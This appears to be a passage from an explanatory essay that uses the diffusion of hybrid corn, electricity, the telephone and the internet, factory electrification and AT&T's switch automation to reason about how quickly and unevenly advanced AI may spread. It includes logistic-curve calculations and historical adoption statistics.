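# What the spread of electricity, the telephone and the internet implies for how fast and how unevenly advanced AI will spread

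## What is diffusion, and how is its speed measured?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to most of the people, households or firms that could use it. Electricity, the telephone and the internet each took decades to spread this far, and each reached some countries and neighbourhoods long before others. Their rollouts, which economists and historians have studied closely, are precedents for estimating how soon advanced AI will change ordinary life. "Advanced AI" here includes today's general models, which write, reason and program on request, and the agents that run on them, which carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one. It also includes the stronger systems that AI companies expect to build next.

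The economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished three stages in the life of a technology: its invention, its innovation (roughly, the first product someone can buy) and its diffusion. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, still uses this scheme. *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) gives several examples of how long the gaps between stages can be. An experiment in 1601 showed that citrus fruit prevents scurvy, but the British Navy did not begin giving sailors oranges and lemons on long voyages until 1795. Francis Ronalds showed naval officials a working telegraph in 1816, but they saw no reason to give up semaphore. The telegraph spread only when railways needed a way to keep trains from colliding on single tracks.

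For nearly two centuries, the cure for scurvy existed but did little for most of the sailors who needed it. What a technology does for most people depends more on its diffusion than on its invention or the first product. According to WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, missing infrastructure, institutional obstacles and reluctance can hold back even a clearly superior technology.

### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

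The standard picture of diffusion comes from the spread of hybrid corn in American farming. Hybrid corn is seed from a controlled cross between inbred lines, and it yielded some 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. In 1918 Donald Jones, at a Connecticut experiment station, worked out a way of crossing that made the seed practical to produce, but farmers could not buy it in commercial quantities until the early 1930s. In Iowa, hybrids then went from 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

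Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, gathered such figures for 31 states and found the same shape almost everywhere: a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. To each state Griliches fitted a logistic curve:

Y = K / (1 + e^-(a+bt))

Y is the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed at time t. Griliches measured t in years from 1940. K is the ceiling on Y. The coefficient b sets how fast Y rises, and the constant a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The constant e is about 2.718. Far back in time, e^-(a+bt) is very large, so Y is close to zero. Far into the future, the same term shrinks toward zero and Y approaches K.

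Adoption follows an S-curve because Y, the level of adoption, grows at a rate of b × Y × (K − Y) / K per year, where K is the ceiling and b sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because Y is small, slow at the end because Y is close to K, and fastest when Y is half of K. At Iowa's midpoint, about a quarter of the state's corn land switched to hybrid seed in a single year.

A useful measure of speed is the time a technology takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K. When Y = 0.1K, 1 + e^-(a+bt) = 10, so e^-(a+bt) = 9 and a + bt = −ln 9 = −2.197. When Y = 0.9K, the same steps give a + bt = +2.197. Subtracting the first result from the second eliminates a and leaves b × (years elapsed) = 4.39, so the climb takes 4.39/b years.

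Iowa had a b of 1.02, so its rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling took 4.39/1.02, or about 4.3 years. Georgia had a b of 0.50 and took about 8.8 years. Georgia's ceiling was also lower, at 80% of corn acreage, so 90% of its ceiling was 72% of its corn land.

Hybrid corn spread late in Georgia as well as slowly. Griliches dated its "origin" in each state to the year adoption passed 10% of its ceiling, which was about 1936 in Iowa and 1948 in Georgia. He attributed the gap to the supply of seed, not to southern farmers. Hybrid corn was "an invention of a method of inventing", because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each region, and good ones for the South did not exist before the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the places where they could sell the most.

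Once the seed was on sale, adoption depended on how profitable it was to farmers. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that a 20% gain in yield adds more bushels on rich land than on poor land, so farmers on rich land switched faster. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, in parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the acreage because they were not profitable on the worse fields. Late, slow and incomplete adoption can thus have three separate causes. Similarly, a country may make little use of AI because its people don't want it, or because nobody yet offers them a version that works in their language at a price they can afford.

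Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data, much like an average, and estimated the ceiling, K, by trying different values until the points fell on a straight line on special graph paper. That works when most of the growth has already happened, but it can't predict the ceiling early on. While Y is small, the curve is almost exactly K × e^(a+bt), which is exponential growth, so a technology heading for 20% of firms can look identical to one heading for 90%. For the same reason, we can't estimate AI's ceiling from its first few years of growth.

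The logistic curve shows adoption rising over time but doesn't explain why. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches described time in the logistic as "essentially exogenous", so the reasons for adoption have to come from elsewhere. WIPO adds that many technologies spread in several waves, as improved versions replace earlier ones.

### Adoption lag, breadth and depth

Almost no farmers planted hybrid corn on all their corn acreage when they first tried it. Its share of Iowa's corn acreage therefore rose both because more farmers tried the seed and because earlier adopters planted more of it. Most statistics on technology combine these two processes in some way, and economists use separate terms to distinguish them.

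**Adoption lag** is the number of years between a technology's invention, anywhere in the world, and its first use in a given country. For the telephone, it runs from 1876 to the country's first line. A single line between two ministries ends the lag, though almost nobody in the country can yet make a call. (Lags have shortened greatly over two centuries.)

**Breadth of use**, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people, households or firms that use a technology at all. For the telephone, it could be the share of families with one at home, which was about 65% in the United States in 1950.

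**Depth of use**, or the intensive margin, is how much people who have the technology use it, measured for example in calls per person. Two countries with a telephone in every home can differ widely in depth of use if a call costs an hour's wages in one of them.

Depth is the hardest of these to measure. Few countries have good records of calls per person going back a century, so researchers use imperfect substitutes, such as telephones installed or kilowatt-hours of electricity per head. Fink and colleagues' estimate of a country's intensity of use combines how many producers use a technology with how many units each one uses, and a country can be low on either.

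Another measure, the usage lag, is the number of years since the United States was at the level of use a country has reached now. Vietnam's usage lag for personal computers was 14 years in 1994, when it had as many per head as the United States had in 1980. The logistic curve suits this kind of data poorly because calls or kilowatt-hours per person have no fixed ceiling like the 100% limit on a share of households. Earlier work that Fink and colleagues cite found that national levels of use do not typically follow a logistic path once the measure includes depth of use.

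The depth of a technology's use can matter more to the economy than its breadth. WIPO notes that even if half of all firms have adopted a technology, its economic effect may be small if most of them barely use it. This matters most for general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Electric power is the usual example, and Frey and Osborne (2015) list the steam engine alongside it in *Technology at Work*. Such technologies tend to need complementary investment in buildings, skills, software and reorganised work before they bring much benefit. The motor car needed roads, fuel stations and repair shops, whereas a farmer who bought hybrid seed had far less to change. AI looks much more like electricity than hybrid seed in this respect, because the same model can draft a contract, answer a customer and write software, and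 each use requires an organisation to change something different.

### "50 million users"

The most widely quoted evidence on the speed of diffusion compares how long technologies took to reach a raw number of users. Frey and Osborne printed a chart credited to the digital strategy team at Citi, the bank that published their report. In that chart, the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users, and the mobile game Angry Birds took 35 days. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that OpenAI's chatbot had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. By these figures, ChatGPT reached twice as many people as the telephone in 1/450 of the time.

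The telephone figure in this comparison has unclear origins. Real Time Economics (2015), a Wall Street Journal column, traced Citi's chart to a New York technologist who had assembled it from material found online. The chart's Angry Birds figure was for a sequel; the original game took a year to reach 50 million downloads. Hannemyr traced the 50-million benchmark to a 1997 Morgan Stanley report on internet retailing. Government reports on both sides of the Atlantic then repeated it, with changes along the way. In one version, the telephone took 34 years. Business Insider's *It took 75 years for the telephone to reach 100 million users* gave another version, from Boston Consulting Group, with the same 75 years but twice as many users.

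Real Time Economics suspected that the 75-year figure referred to American households with a telephone. That cannot be right if the date is the early 1950s, because the country had only about 30 million home telephones in 1950. A count of all telephones, including those in offices, fits much better. *Pres. Eisenhower Gets 50 Millionth Phone*, a 1953 newspaper report, describes a White House ceremony for the 50 millionth telephone in service in the United States. The first commercial exchange had opened in New Haven in 1878, 75 years earlier.

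One telephone on a kitchen wall served a whole family, so counting telephones understates the number of users. Hannemyr instead multiplied the number of American households with a telephone by the average household size and found that, counting from the same New Haven exchange, the telephone took about 43 years to reach 50 million people. This method overcounts, since it includes infants and others who never used a telephone, but it comes closer to what "users" means for an app. With the same country, starting date and target, the telephone therefore took about 43 years if one counts people, or 75 if one counts telephones.

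Starting dates cause at least as much trouble. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce wrote that radio "was in existence 38 years" before it had 50 million listeners, whereas the internet needed four years "once it was opened to the general public". The 38 years came from the Morgan Stanley report, which started radio's clock in 1922, after commercial broadcasting had begun, and, as Real Time Economics noted, counted homes instead of listeners. The internet's four years depend on the starting date: the department counted from 1993, when an early graphical web browser came out, although the underlying technology dated from the 1960s. Hannemyr lists seven defensible birthdays for the internet, and the choice among them changes the answer completely. Surveys put American internet users at just over 50 million in December 1997, as the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported, which gives the following:

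| Clock starts with | Year | Years to 50 million US users |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of packet switching, the method that carries internet data | 1964 | 33 |
| ARPANET, the first network of this kind | 1969 | 28 |
| The Internet Protocol | 1983 | 14 |
| First commercial internet providers | 1989 | 8 |
| Mosaic, a graphical browser for home computers | 1993 | 4 |

Hannemyr counted from the year each technology took its mass-market form (1920 for radio, 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet) and found that all three reached 50 million Americans in under ten years.

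The size of the population matters too. Fifty million telephones in 1953 meant nearly one for every three Americans, while 50 million internet users in 1997 were little more than a fifth of the country. As a share of the population, the internet spread somewhat more slowly than radio and television had. ChatGPT's 100 million users were spread across the world, so they were little more than one person in a hundred.

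ChatGPT's two months should be examined in the same way, because they are counted from the release of a free mass product, the date that makes adoption look fastest. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* considers earlier dates. Starting from GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, would add about two years, and starting from language models in general would stretch the period to decades. Epoch AI rejects the longest version because the early models were so much less useful. That seems right, though the same reasoning would justify a later start date for the telephone, which at first worked only over about twenty miles.

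AI still leads when adoption is measured in shares instead of raw numbers. Epoch AI estimated that a tenth of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within two years of its release, while the trend across earlier household technologies suggested about eight years. This compares individuals with households, which probably understates AI's lead, since a household counts as soon as one member has the device. A larger reservation is that ChatGPT's users already owned the phones and computers it runs on. Scott Stern, an economist at MIT, made this point about apps in general to Real Time Economics: telephone companies had to string wires and build exchanges before anyone could call. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, so its adoption lag was close to zero. These figures all measure lag and breadth, so a person who typed one question in January 2023 counts as much as someone who used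 it all day.

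## How long did electricity, the telephone and the internet take to reach most people?

Measuring adoption by the share of households avoids most of the problems with the "50 million" comparisons. The dates below come from US records of these shares, which are the longest of any country. "About" marks a date that falls between surveys or before regular surveys began.

| | First commercial service | 10% of homes | 50% of homes | 90% of homes | Years to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 50% to 90% |
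|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | about 1908 | about 1924 | late 1940s | 26 | 16 | about 23 |
| Telephone | 1878 | about 1903 | 1946 | 1970 | 25 | 43 | 24 |
| Internet | 1995 | about 1996 | 2001 | about 2021 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The internet reached half of American homes six years after it fully opened to commercial use. Electricity took 42 years to reach half of homes, and the telephone took 68. Going from 50% to 90% took 20 to 24 years for all three, so almost all of the internet's lead came from reaching the first 50% sooner.

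### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in September 1882, on Pearl Street in New York's Financial District. Edison chose the site because many potential customers and investors were nearby. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the station supplied one square mile through nearly 100,000 feet of buried copper wire, and after a month it had 59 customers with about 400 lamps in total. The station was not profitable at first.

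Seventeen years later, in 1899, electricity lit only 3% of American homes, according to the economic historian Paul David. Gizmodo puts the share at 35% in 1920 and nearly 68% in 1929. No survey recorded when the share reached 10%, but a logistic curve can estimate the year. If Y is the share of homes and its ceiling is 100%, ln(Y / (1 − Y)) rises by the same amount, b, every year. It rose from −3.48 in 1899 to −0.62 in 1920, so b is about 0.136. A curve with that slope crosses 10% in 1908 and 50% in 1924.

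The same curve reaches 90% in about 1941, which is too early. The 1940 census, the first to ask Americans how they lit their homes, found electric light in 78.7% of them. Two early points predicted the halfway date almost exactly, but not how slow the last part of the spread would be.

Farms account for much of the shortfall. By 1930, nearly nine in ten urban and non-farm rural homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did (Sablik, 2020, *Electrifying Rural America*). The farm share was still only 10.9% in 1935 (Rural Electrification Administration, *Rural Lines—USA*). It was 25% in 1940, according to NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives, and roughly half at the end of the Second World War. A decade later, farms had nearly caught up with cities.

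These farm figures also show when the country reached 90%. Farm homes were still about one in seven of all homes in the 1950 U.S. census. If half of them lacked power in 1945, that half alone made up at least 7% of American homes, and some homes in towns had no supply either. The country must therefore have passed 90% in the late 1940s. The national curve combines a curve for towns with one for farms, which ran about a generation behind.

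The cost of power lines held farms back. By 1915 engineers could send power 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. But utilities estimated that a rural line cost as much as $2,000 a mile, more than $30,000 in 2020 money, and they often asked the farmer to pay for it. In 1923 the electric industry's trade association ran a trial near Red Wing, Minnesota, where a six-mile line served 20 farms. At $2,000 a mile, that comes to $600 a farm, not including wiring the buildings or buying lamps. In a city, a mile of line would have passed hundreds of customers.

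In general farming areas, electricity companies rarely ran a line more than a mile or two beyond a town, and only after working out how much they could earn from each farm along it. The farmers would have been good customers. Sablik cites a later estimate that electricity was worth 24% of a typical farm's annual income to its owner. By the end of the 1930s, engineers working for the federal rural electrification programme had cut the average cost of a line to less than $825 a mile, partly by using simpler wiring and setting the poles farther apart.

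In towns, where wiring cost little per customer, the price of electricity mattered more. Households paid just under 17 cents a kilowatt-hour around 1900 and about 4.3 cents in 1937. Much of the drop came from better power stations, which burned less than a quarter as much fuel per kilowatt-hour in 1932 as in 1902.

Some other countries brought electricity to their farms much sooner than the United States. In 1935 nearly 95% of rural French families and 85% of rural Danish families had central power, compared with 10% in the United States, according to RFD-TV, a rural broadcaster. A broadcaster is a weak source, and the figures may not all count the same thing, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would not close it. Both countries were more densely settled than the American Plains, so each mile of wire passed more homes.

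Homes also kept using more electricity after they were wired. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, shows residential consumption rising from 9.8 billion kilowatt-hours in 1929 to 24.1 billion in 1940, while the share of homes with power rose only from 68% to 79%. Between 1950 and 1970, when nearly every home already had electricity, residential use grew more than sixfold, to 453 billion.

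### The telephone

The date when telephones reached 10% of households is harder to establish because the official household series starts in 1920. *Historical Statistics* lists about 1.4 million telephones in 1900, including those in offices, for some 16 million households, so fewer than 10% of homes could have had one. By 1905 there were about 4.1 million. Telephones probably reached 10% of households around 1903.

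In 1920, 35.0% of households had a telephone, almost exactly the share that had electricity. Electricity then doubled its share in nine years. The telephone reached only 41.6% by 1929, according to *Selected Communications Media* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003), and then went into reverse:

| Year | Households with a telephone |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 35.0% |
| 1929 | 41.6% |
| 1931 | 39.2% |
| 1933 | 31.3% |
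| 1937 | 34.3% |
| 1940 | 36.9% |
| 1942 | 42.2% |
| 1946 | 51.4% |

The share of households with a telephone fell by a quarter in four years and did not pass its 1929 level again until 1942. The exchanges and most of the wires were still there, and the telephone worked as well as before, but people's incomes had fallen. A family short of money could save on a regular bill by giving up its telephone.

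Use of other technologies in the same homes kept growing. Radio, which was free to listen to once a household had bought a set, went from 39% of households in 1930 to 73% in 1940. Residential electricity use rose by a fifth between 1929 and 1933, although the country's total use of electricity fell. Unlike a loss of radio listeners, a loss of telephone subscribers can feed on itself, because each neighbour who cancels leaves the remaining subscribers with one person fewer to call. Desjardins, in *A brief history of technology*, says the telephone spread slowly partly because it was not worth much until enough other people had one.

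Among farmers, the decline in telephone ownership began well before the Depression. The US Department of Agriculture's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States* shows the share of farms with a telephone falling from 38.7% (2.5 million farms) in 1920 to 34.0% in 1930 and 25.0% (1.5 million) in 1940. Farm incomes had been weak since the end of the First World War boom, which fits the early start. In 1950 the share was 38.2%, still just below its 1920 level.

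Farms gave up telephones even in states where most had one. In 1920, when barely a third of American homes had a telephone, 86% of Iowa's farms and 76% of Nebraska's did. By 1940 Nebraska's share had fallen to 43%, and Mississippi's had fallen from 10% to under 3%. So a technology can reach three-quarters of a population and still lose almost half of its users when money is tight.

Even so, far more farms had telephones than electricity. In 1935 Morris Cooke, the first head of the Rural Electrification Administration, cited a survey of the Mississippi Valley that found four farms with a telephone, and seven with a car, for every farm with electric power. A telephone wire carries only a small current, so a farm line could be much lighter than a power line.

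The share of households with a telephone rose again after the war, passing half in 1946 and 90% in 1970. The 1970 date may be a little early, because the figures for the 1970s are probably too high. They rise to 98% in 1979 and then drop to 93% in 1980, when the basis of the figures changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* likewise found 7% of homes without a telephone in 1980. Access also varied widely between states. In 1960, about one in five homes nationwide had no telephone, but in Mississippi 55% had none.

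Epoch AI says the telephone took about six decades to go from zero to 70% of American households. It took 77 years if we count from the New Haven exchange of 1878. The shorter figure probably comes from a chart that starts around 1900, after the years when the telephone spread most slowly.

### The internet

The internet has many possible starting dates, and the table uses 1995, when the US government retired the publicly funded backbone network whose rules had restricted commercial traffic. Counting from the first commercial providers in 1989 would add six years to the early stage and wouldn't change the later ones. The Commerce Department's household surveys found that about 19% of homes had the internet in October 1997 and half had it by September 2001. A logistic curve through those two points, extended backwards, reaches 10% at the end of 1995 or in early 1996.

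In those early years, most home users connected by dial-up. A modem turned a computer's data into tones that an ordinary telephone line could carry, and 94% of American households had a telephone in 1995. A family needed a computer, a modem and a subscription, but no new cable to the house. The internet reached half the country in six years over a network that telephone companies had spent more than a century building.

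Two later additions to the television set offer a cleaner comparison, because only one needed a new wire. The videocassette recorder, which needed only a television and a socket, went from 11% of homes with a television in 1984 to 58% in 1988. Cable television, which needed a line to every house, took 16 years to make a similar gain, from 10% in 1973 to 53% in 1989. The wire cannot explain the whole difference, because federal rules held cable back for part of the 1970s and the two products were not equally attractive. Television itself had spread fast through homes that already had electricity, from 9% in 1950 to 56% in 1954 and 90% in 1962.

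To provide broadband, a faster connection that is always on, companies had to upgrade telephone or cable television lines, or lay fibre. By 2000 about 68% of homes with a television already had cable, which gave the cable companies a head start. Broadband reached half of American homes around 2007. As with electricity, rural areas came last because there are few customers on each mile of line. Sablik noted in 2020 that rural communities were still less likely than cities to have a reliable fixed connection.

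Mobile internet doesn't need a wire to each house. Carriers had to build and upgrade masts, but one mast serves everybody within range, and many people already carried a phone. In Census surveys, about 90% of American homes had a broadband subscription in 2021, counting those whose only connection was a smartphone's data plan. Counting only fixed connections would put the 90% mark later. Someone who applies for a job on a phone with a monthly data limit is online, but has much less to work with than someone with a computer and a fibre line.

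Epoch AI fitted a line to a range of household technologies and found that the time to reach 70% of American homes fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. The internet's rise was slow in its second half, and it had not reached 70% when Epoch AI's data ended in 2005, so the fit leaves it out, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The finding that spread has become quicker is sound for the technologies it covers, but it does not show whether the last tenth or fifth of households also get a technology sooner. In the three cases here, they did so by only a few years.

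### The two billion people still offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard world count of internet users. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet this year, up from 74% in 2025, and that 2 billion do not. (The agency has revised its 2025 total from 6.0 billion to 6.1 billion, so comparing the 2026 total with the original 2025 one overstates the year's growth by half.) If the share kept rising by two percentage points a year, it would reach 90% in 2033, but the American curves give little reason to expect it to keep that pace.

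Most of these 2 billion people live within reach of a mobile network. An estimated 97% of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G signal, which leaves about 250 million people without one. Even if all 250 million are offline, some 1.7 billion other people are offline in places where a phone would work, and for them the cost per mile of wire is no longer the obstacle.

Price relative to income is still a barrier to internet use. The cheapest standard basket of mobile data has a median price worldwide of 1.2% of average national income per person. In the least developed countries it is 6.1%, three times the 2% that governments and agencies use as a target. The same basket takes a larger share of poor people's income than these averages suggest. Many people also lack a device. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone of some kind, but only 32% of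 the population uses the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. ITU also stresses digital skills, which a cheaper data plan does not provide.

The gap between town and country has also persisted, even though people no longer need a wire to connect. Worldwide, 82% of people in urban areas are online, compared with 63% in rural areas. This gap is much narrower than the one between American cities and farms in 1930, but the people still offline again live mostly outside towns.

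Counting countries instead of people gives a much more encouraging picture. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) find in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* that the telegraph and the telephone each took about 50 years to spread globally, while 4G mobile service took two. They attribute much of the change to digital technologies needing less new physical infrastructure. But the share of people covered still varies widely between countries. The next generation, 5G, reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones.

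People who get online in poorer countries also use less data. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income countries.

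## Why did productivity rise decades after the first power stations?

Households could use electric light the evening they were connected, but factories took much longer to benefit. Edison's Pearl Street station opened in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used electricity to drive machinery the following year. Yet American factories did not become much more productive until after the First World War. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) date the change using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

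Much of the delay arose because manufacturers had laid out their factories around steam engines, and electricity offered little advantage over steam until they changed the layout.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there down to the machines. More belts ran through holes in the ceilings to the floors above. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and owners built factories with several floors to keep every machine close to the engine.

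All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

The first manufacturers to use electricity kept nearly all of this. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and belted the motor to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill's owners got cheap power over wires from a dam upriver, but the work upstairs did not change.

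During the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. A department could now switch off its motor when it had no work, and factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

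The large gains came from "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. It looked extravagant at first because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. A motor shared by a group only had to meet the group's average load, whereas each separate motor had to meet its own machine's peak. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of production, so materials moved straight through the plant. They could use single-storey buildings with lighter walls and roofs, which no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. Cranes could travel overhead where belts used to run, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

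Some engineers understood that the main benefit of electric motors was higher output almost twenty years before national productivity took off. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His examples came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, and the successful ones were probably more willing to talk about it.

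### Why most manufacturers waited

*Power in manufacturing*, a table by Atack and Bateman in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives the horsepower of factory equipment. The first column of figures below, calculated from that table, is electric motors' share of total horsepower. The second shows how much of the motor capacity ran on electricity from outside the factory.

| Year | Motors as a share of factory horsepower | Share of motor capacity using purchased electricity |
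|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

(Devine and David and Wright use a larger total, and put the 1929 share at just under 80%.)

Factories electrified slightly ahead of homes, 68% of which had power in 1929. But the factory figures don't distinguish a motor that turned an old line shaft from one built into a new machine, so they overstate how far factories had changed. Nobody collected national figures on unit drive, but Devine concludes from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept an electric motor on its old line shafts until 1962.

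Factory owners had good reasons to wait. A steam engine and its shafts lasted for decades, and few owners would scrap them while they still worked. Tool makers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but their speed was hard to vary, so these motors suited factories only as machines became more specialised.

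Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 nearly two-thirds of factory motor capacity ran on power that manufacturers generated on site, and many small firms could not afford to generate their own. Utilities then built larger stations with steam turbines and linked them over wider areas, and the real price of their power fell substantially from about 1914. Some utilities also helped manufacturers switch to electric power. In 1905, for example, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend them motors and do the engineering work for free.

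A manufacturer who wanted the full benefit of an electric motor also had to invest in new machines, a new layout and often a new building.

### What else happened in the 1920s

Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s. Devine, using figures from the economist John Kendrick, reports that output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929, although hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%. David and Wright found that TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a cause common to most of manufacturing. Industries that had electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

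But labour had become much more expensive at the same time. Before the war, more than a million immigrants arrived from Europe each year. The war interrupted this immigration, and Congress closed it off with laws in 1921 and 1924. Relative to prices in general, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to waste less of their workers' time, and a factory without shafts let them do so. David and Wright attribute the surge to the two changes together. Estimates of electricity's own contribution range from a quarter to a half of manufacturing TFP growth during the decade.

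### What happened at individual mills

National figures can't show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that became more productive. The original returns from the manufacturing census of this period no longer exist, so Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used reports from North Carolina's labour department that listed individual factories. Damron traced 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

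Electrified mills were more productive than the others, but perhaps only because well-run mills bought motors first. Damron therefore compared each mill's change in productivity after electrification with the change over the same period at mills that did not electrify. Output per worker rose by about 10% more in the mills that electrified, and TFP by about 9% more. This comparison removes lasting differences between mills, but it would still overstate the effect of electricity if, say, a new manager bought the motors and improved the mill in other ways at the same time. That is less of a worry because a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify.

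The gain seems to have depended on switching entirely to electricity. Mills that ran on electricity alone were about 11% more productive than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water had no significant advantage. This comparison doesn't follow mills through the change, so it is weaker evidence than the first. The extra power and machinery per worker explained little of the gain, and electrified mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron concludes that the mills must have rearranged their work, although the state's reports did not record floor plans.

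If every factory in the country had electrified during the 1920s and gained as much as these cotton mills, manufacturing TFP would have risen by 9%, but it rose by 76%. Cotton mills may have had less to gain than other factories. In a smaller sample from other industries, electrification raised output per worker by about 25%. But the gap between 9% and 76% also suggests that much of the growth came from later redesign, new buildings and causes other than electricity.

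Damron's evidence on the delays fits Devine's. Mills with steam engines switched to electricity sooner than mills on rivers, where power cost almost nothing once the owners had installed a wheel. Large mills switched sooner than small ones. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Corporations were also more likely to use it than individual owners, mostly because they had more capital.

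New mills had no old equipment to replace, and after 1915 nearly all of them opened with electricity. Only 19 of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 did not use it. Three of the 19 had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

### Why AT&T took until 1978 to automate its switchboards

A company with plenty of capital and engineers could also be slow to adopt a new technology. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and did not replace its last local operators until 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why this took so long.

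Part of the first thirty years was spent improving the switch itself, which did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the 1910s. But AT&T had also built its whole business around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who had the wrong number, and handled emergencies. Removing them required new handsets, directories, buildings and accounting methods, and a campaign to teach the public to dial. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial had only digits. AT&T therefore printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

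Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can make a better machine unprofitable. Each activity in a company, such as billing, combines its own task with one task that all the activities share, which here is connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2. Using the same kind of technology for both, whether manual or automatic, saves a further β. If the cost without any of these savings is 1, the possibilities are:

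- both tasks manual: 1 − β
- only the shared task automated: 1 − α/2
- both tasks automated: 1 − α − β

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The manual system costs 0.85 per unit. Automating only the connection of calls raises this to 0.90, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator at that task. Automating this shared task alone raises costs whenever β is larger than α/2. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the company must pay to change everything at once.

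This helps explain the wait until 1919, but the spread of automatic switching over the next 59 years depended more on the size of towns. With n subscribers, operators must be able to make n(n − 1)/2 different connections. That is about a billion for 45,000 subscribers, but only about 2 million for 2,000, roughly the population of Santa Catalina Island in 1978. Automatic switching therefore saved a great deal in big cities and very little in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones.

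AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a company with competitors might have automated faster. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators allowed AT&T to raise its rates to cover new equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. They add that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But both countries' telephone services were state-run monopolies, so neither case shows how fast a company with competitors would have automated.

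### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet growth in US total factor productivity fell from about 1.4% a year in 1929–66 to almost nothing in 1966–89. Economists called this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox.

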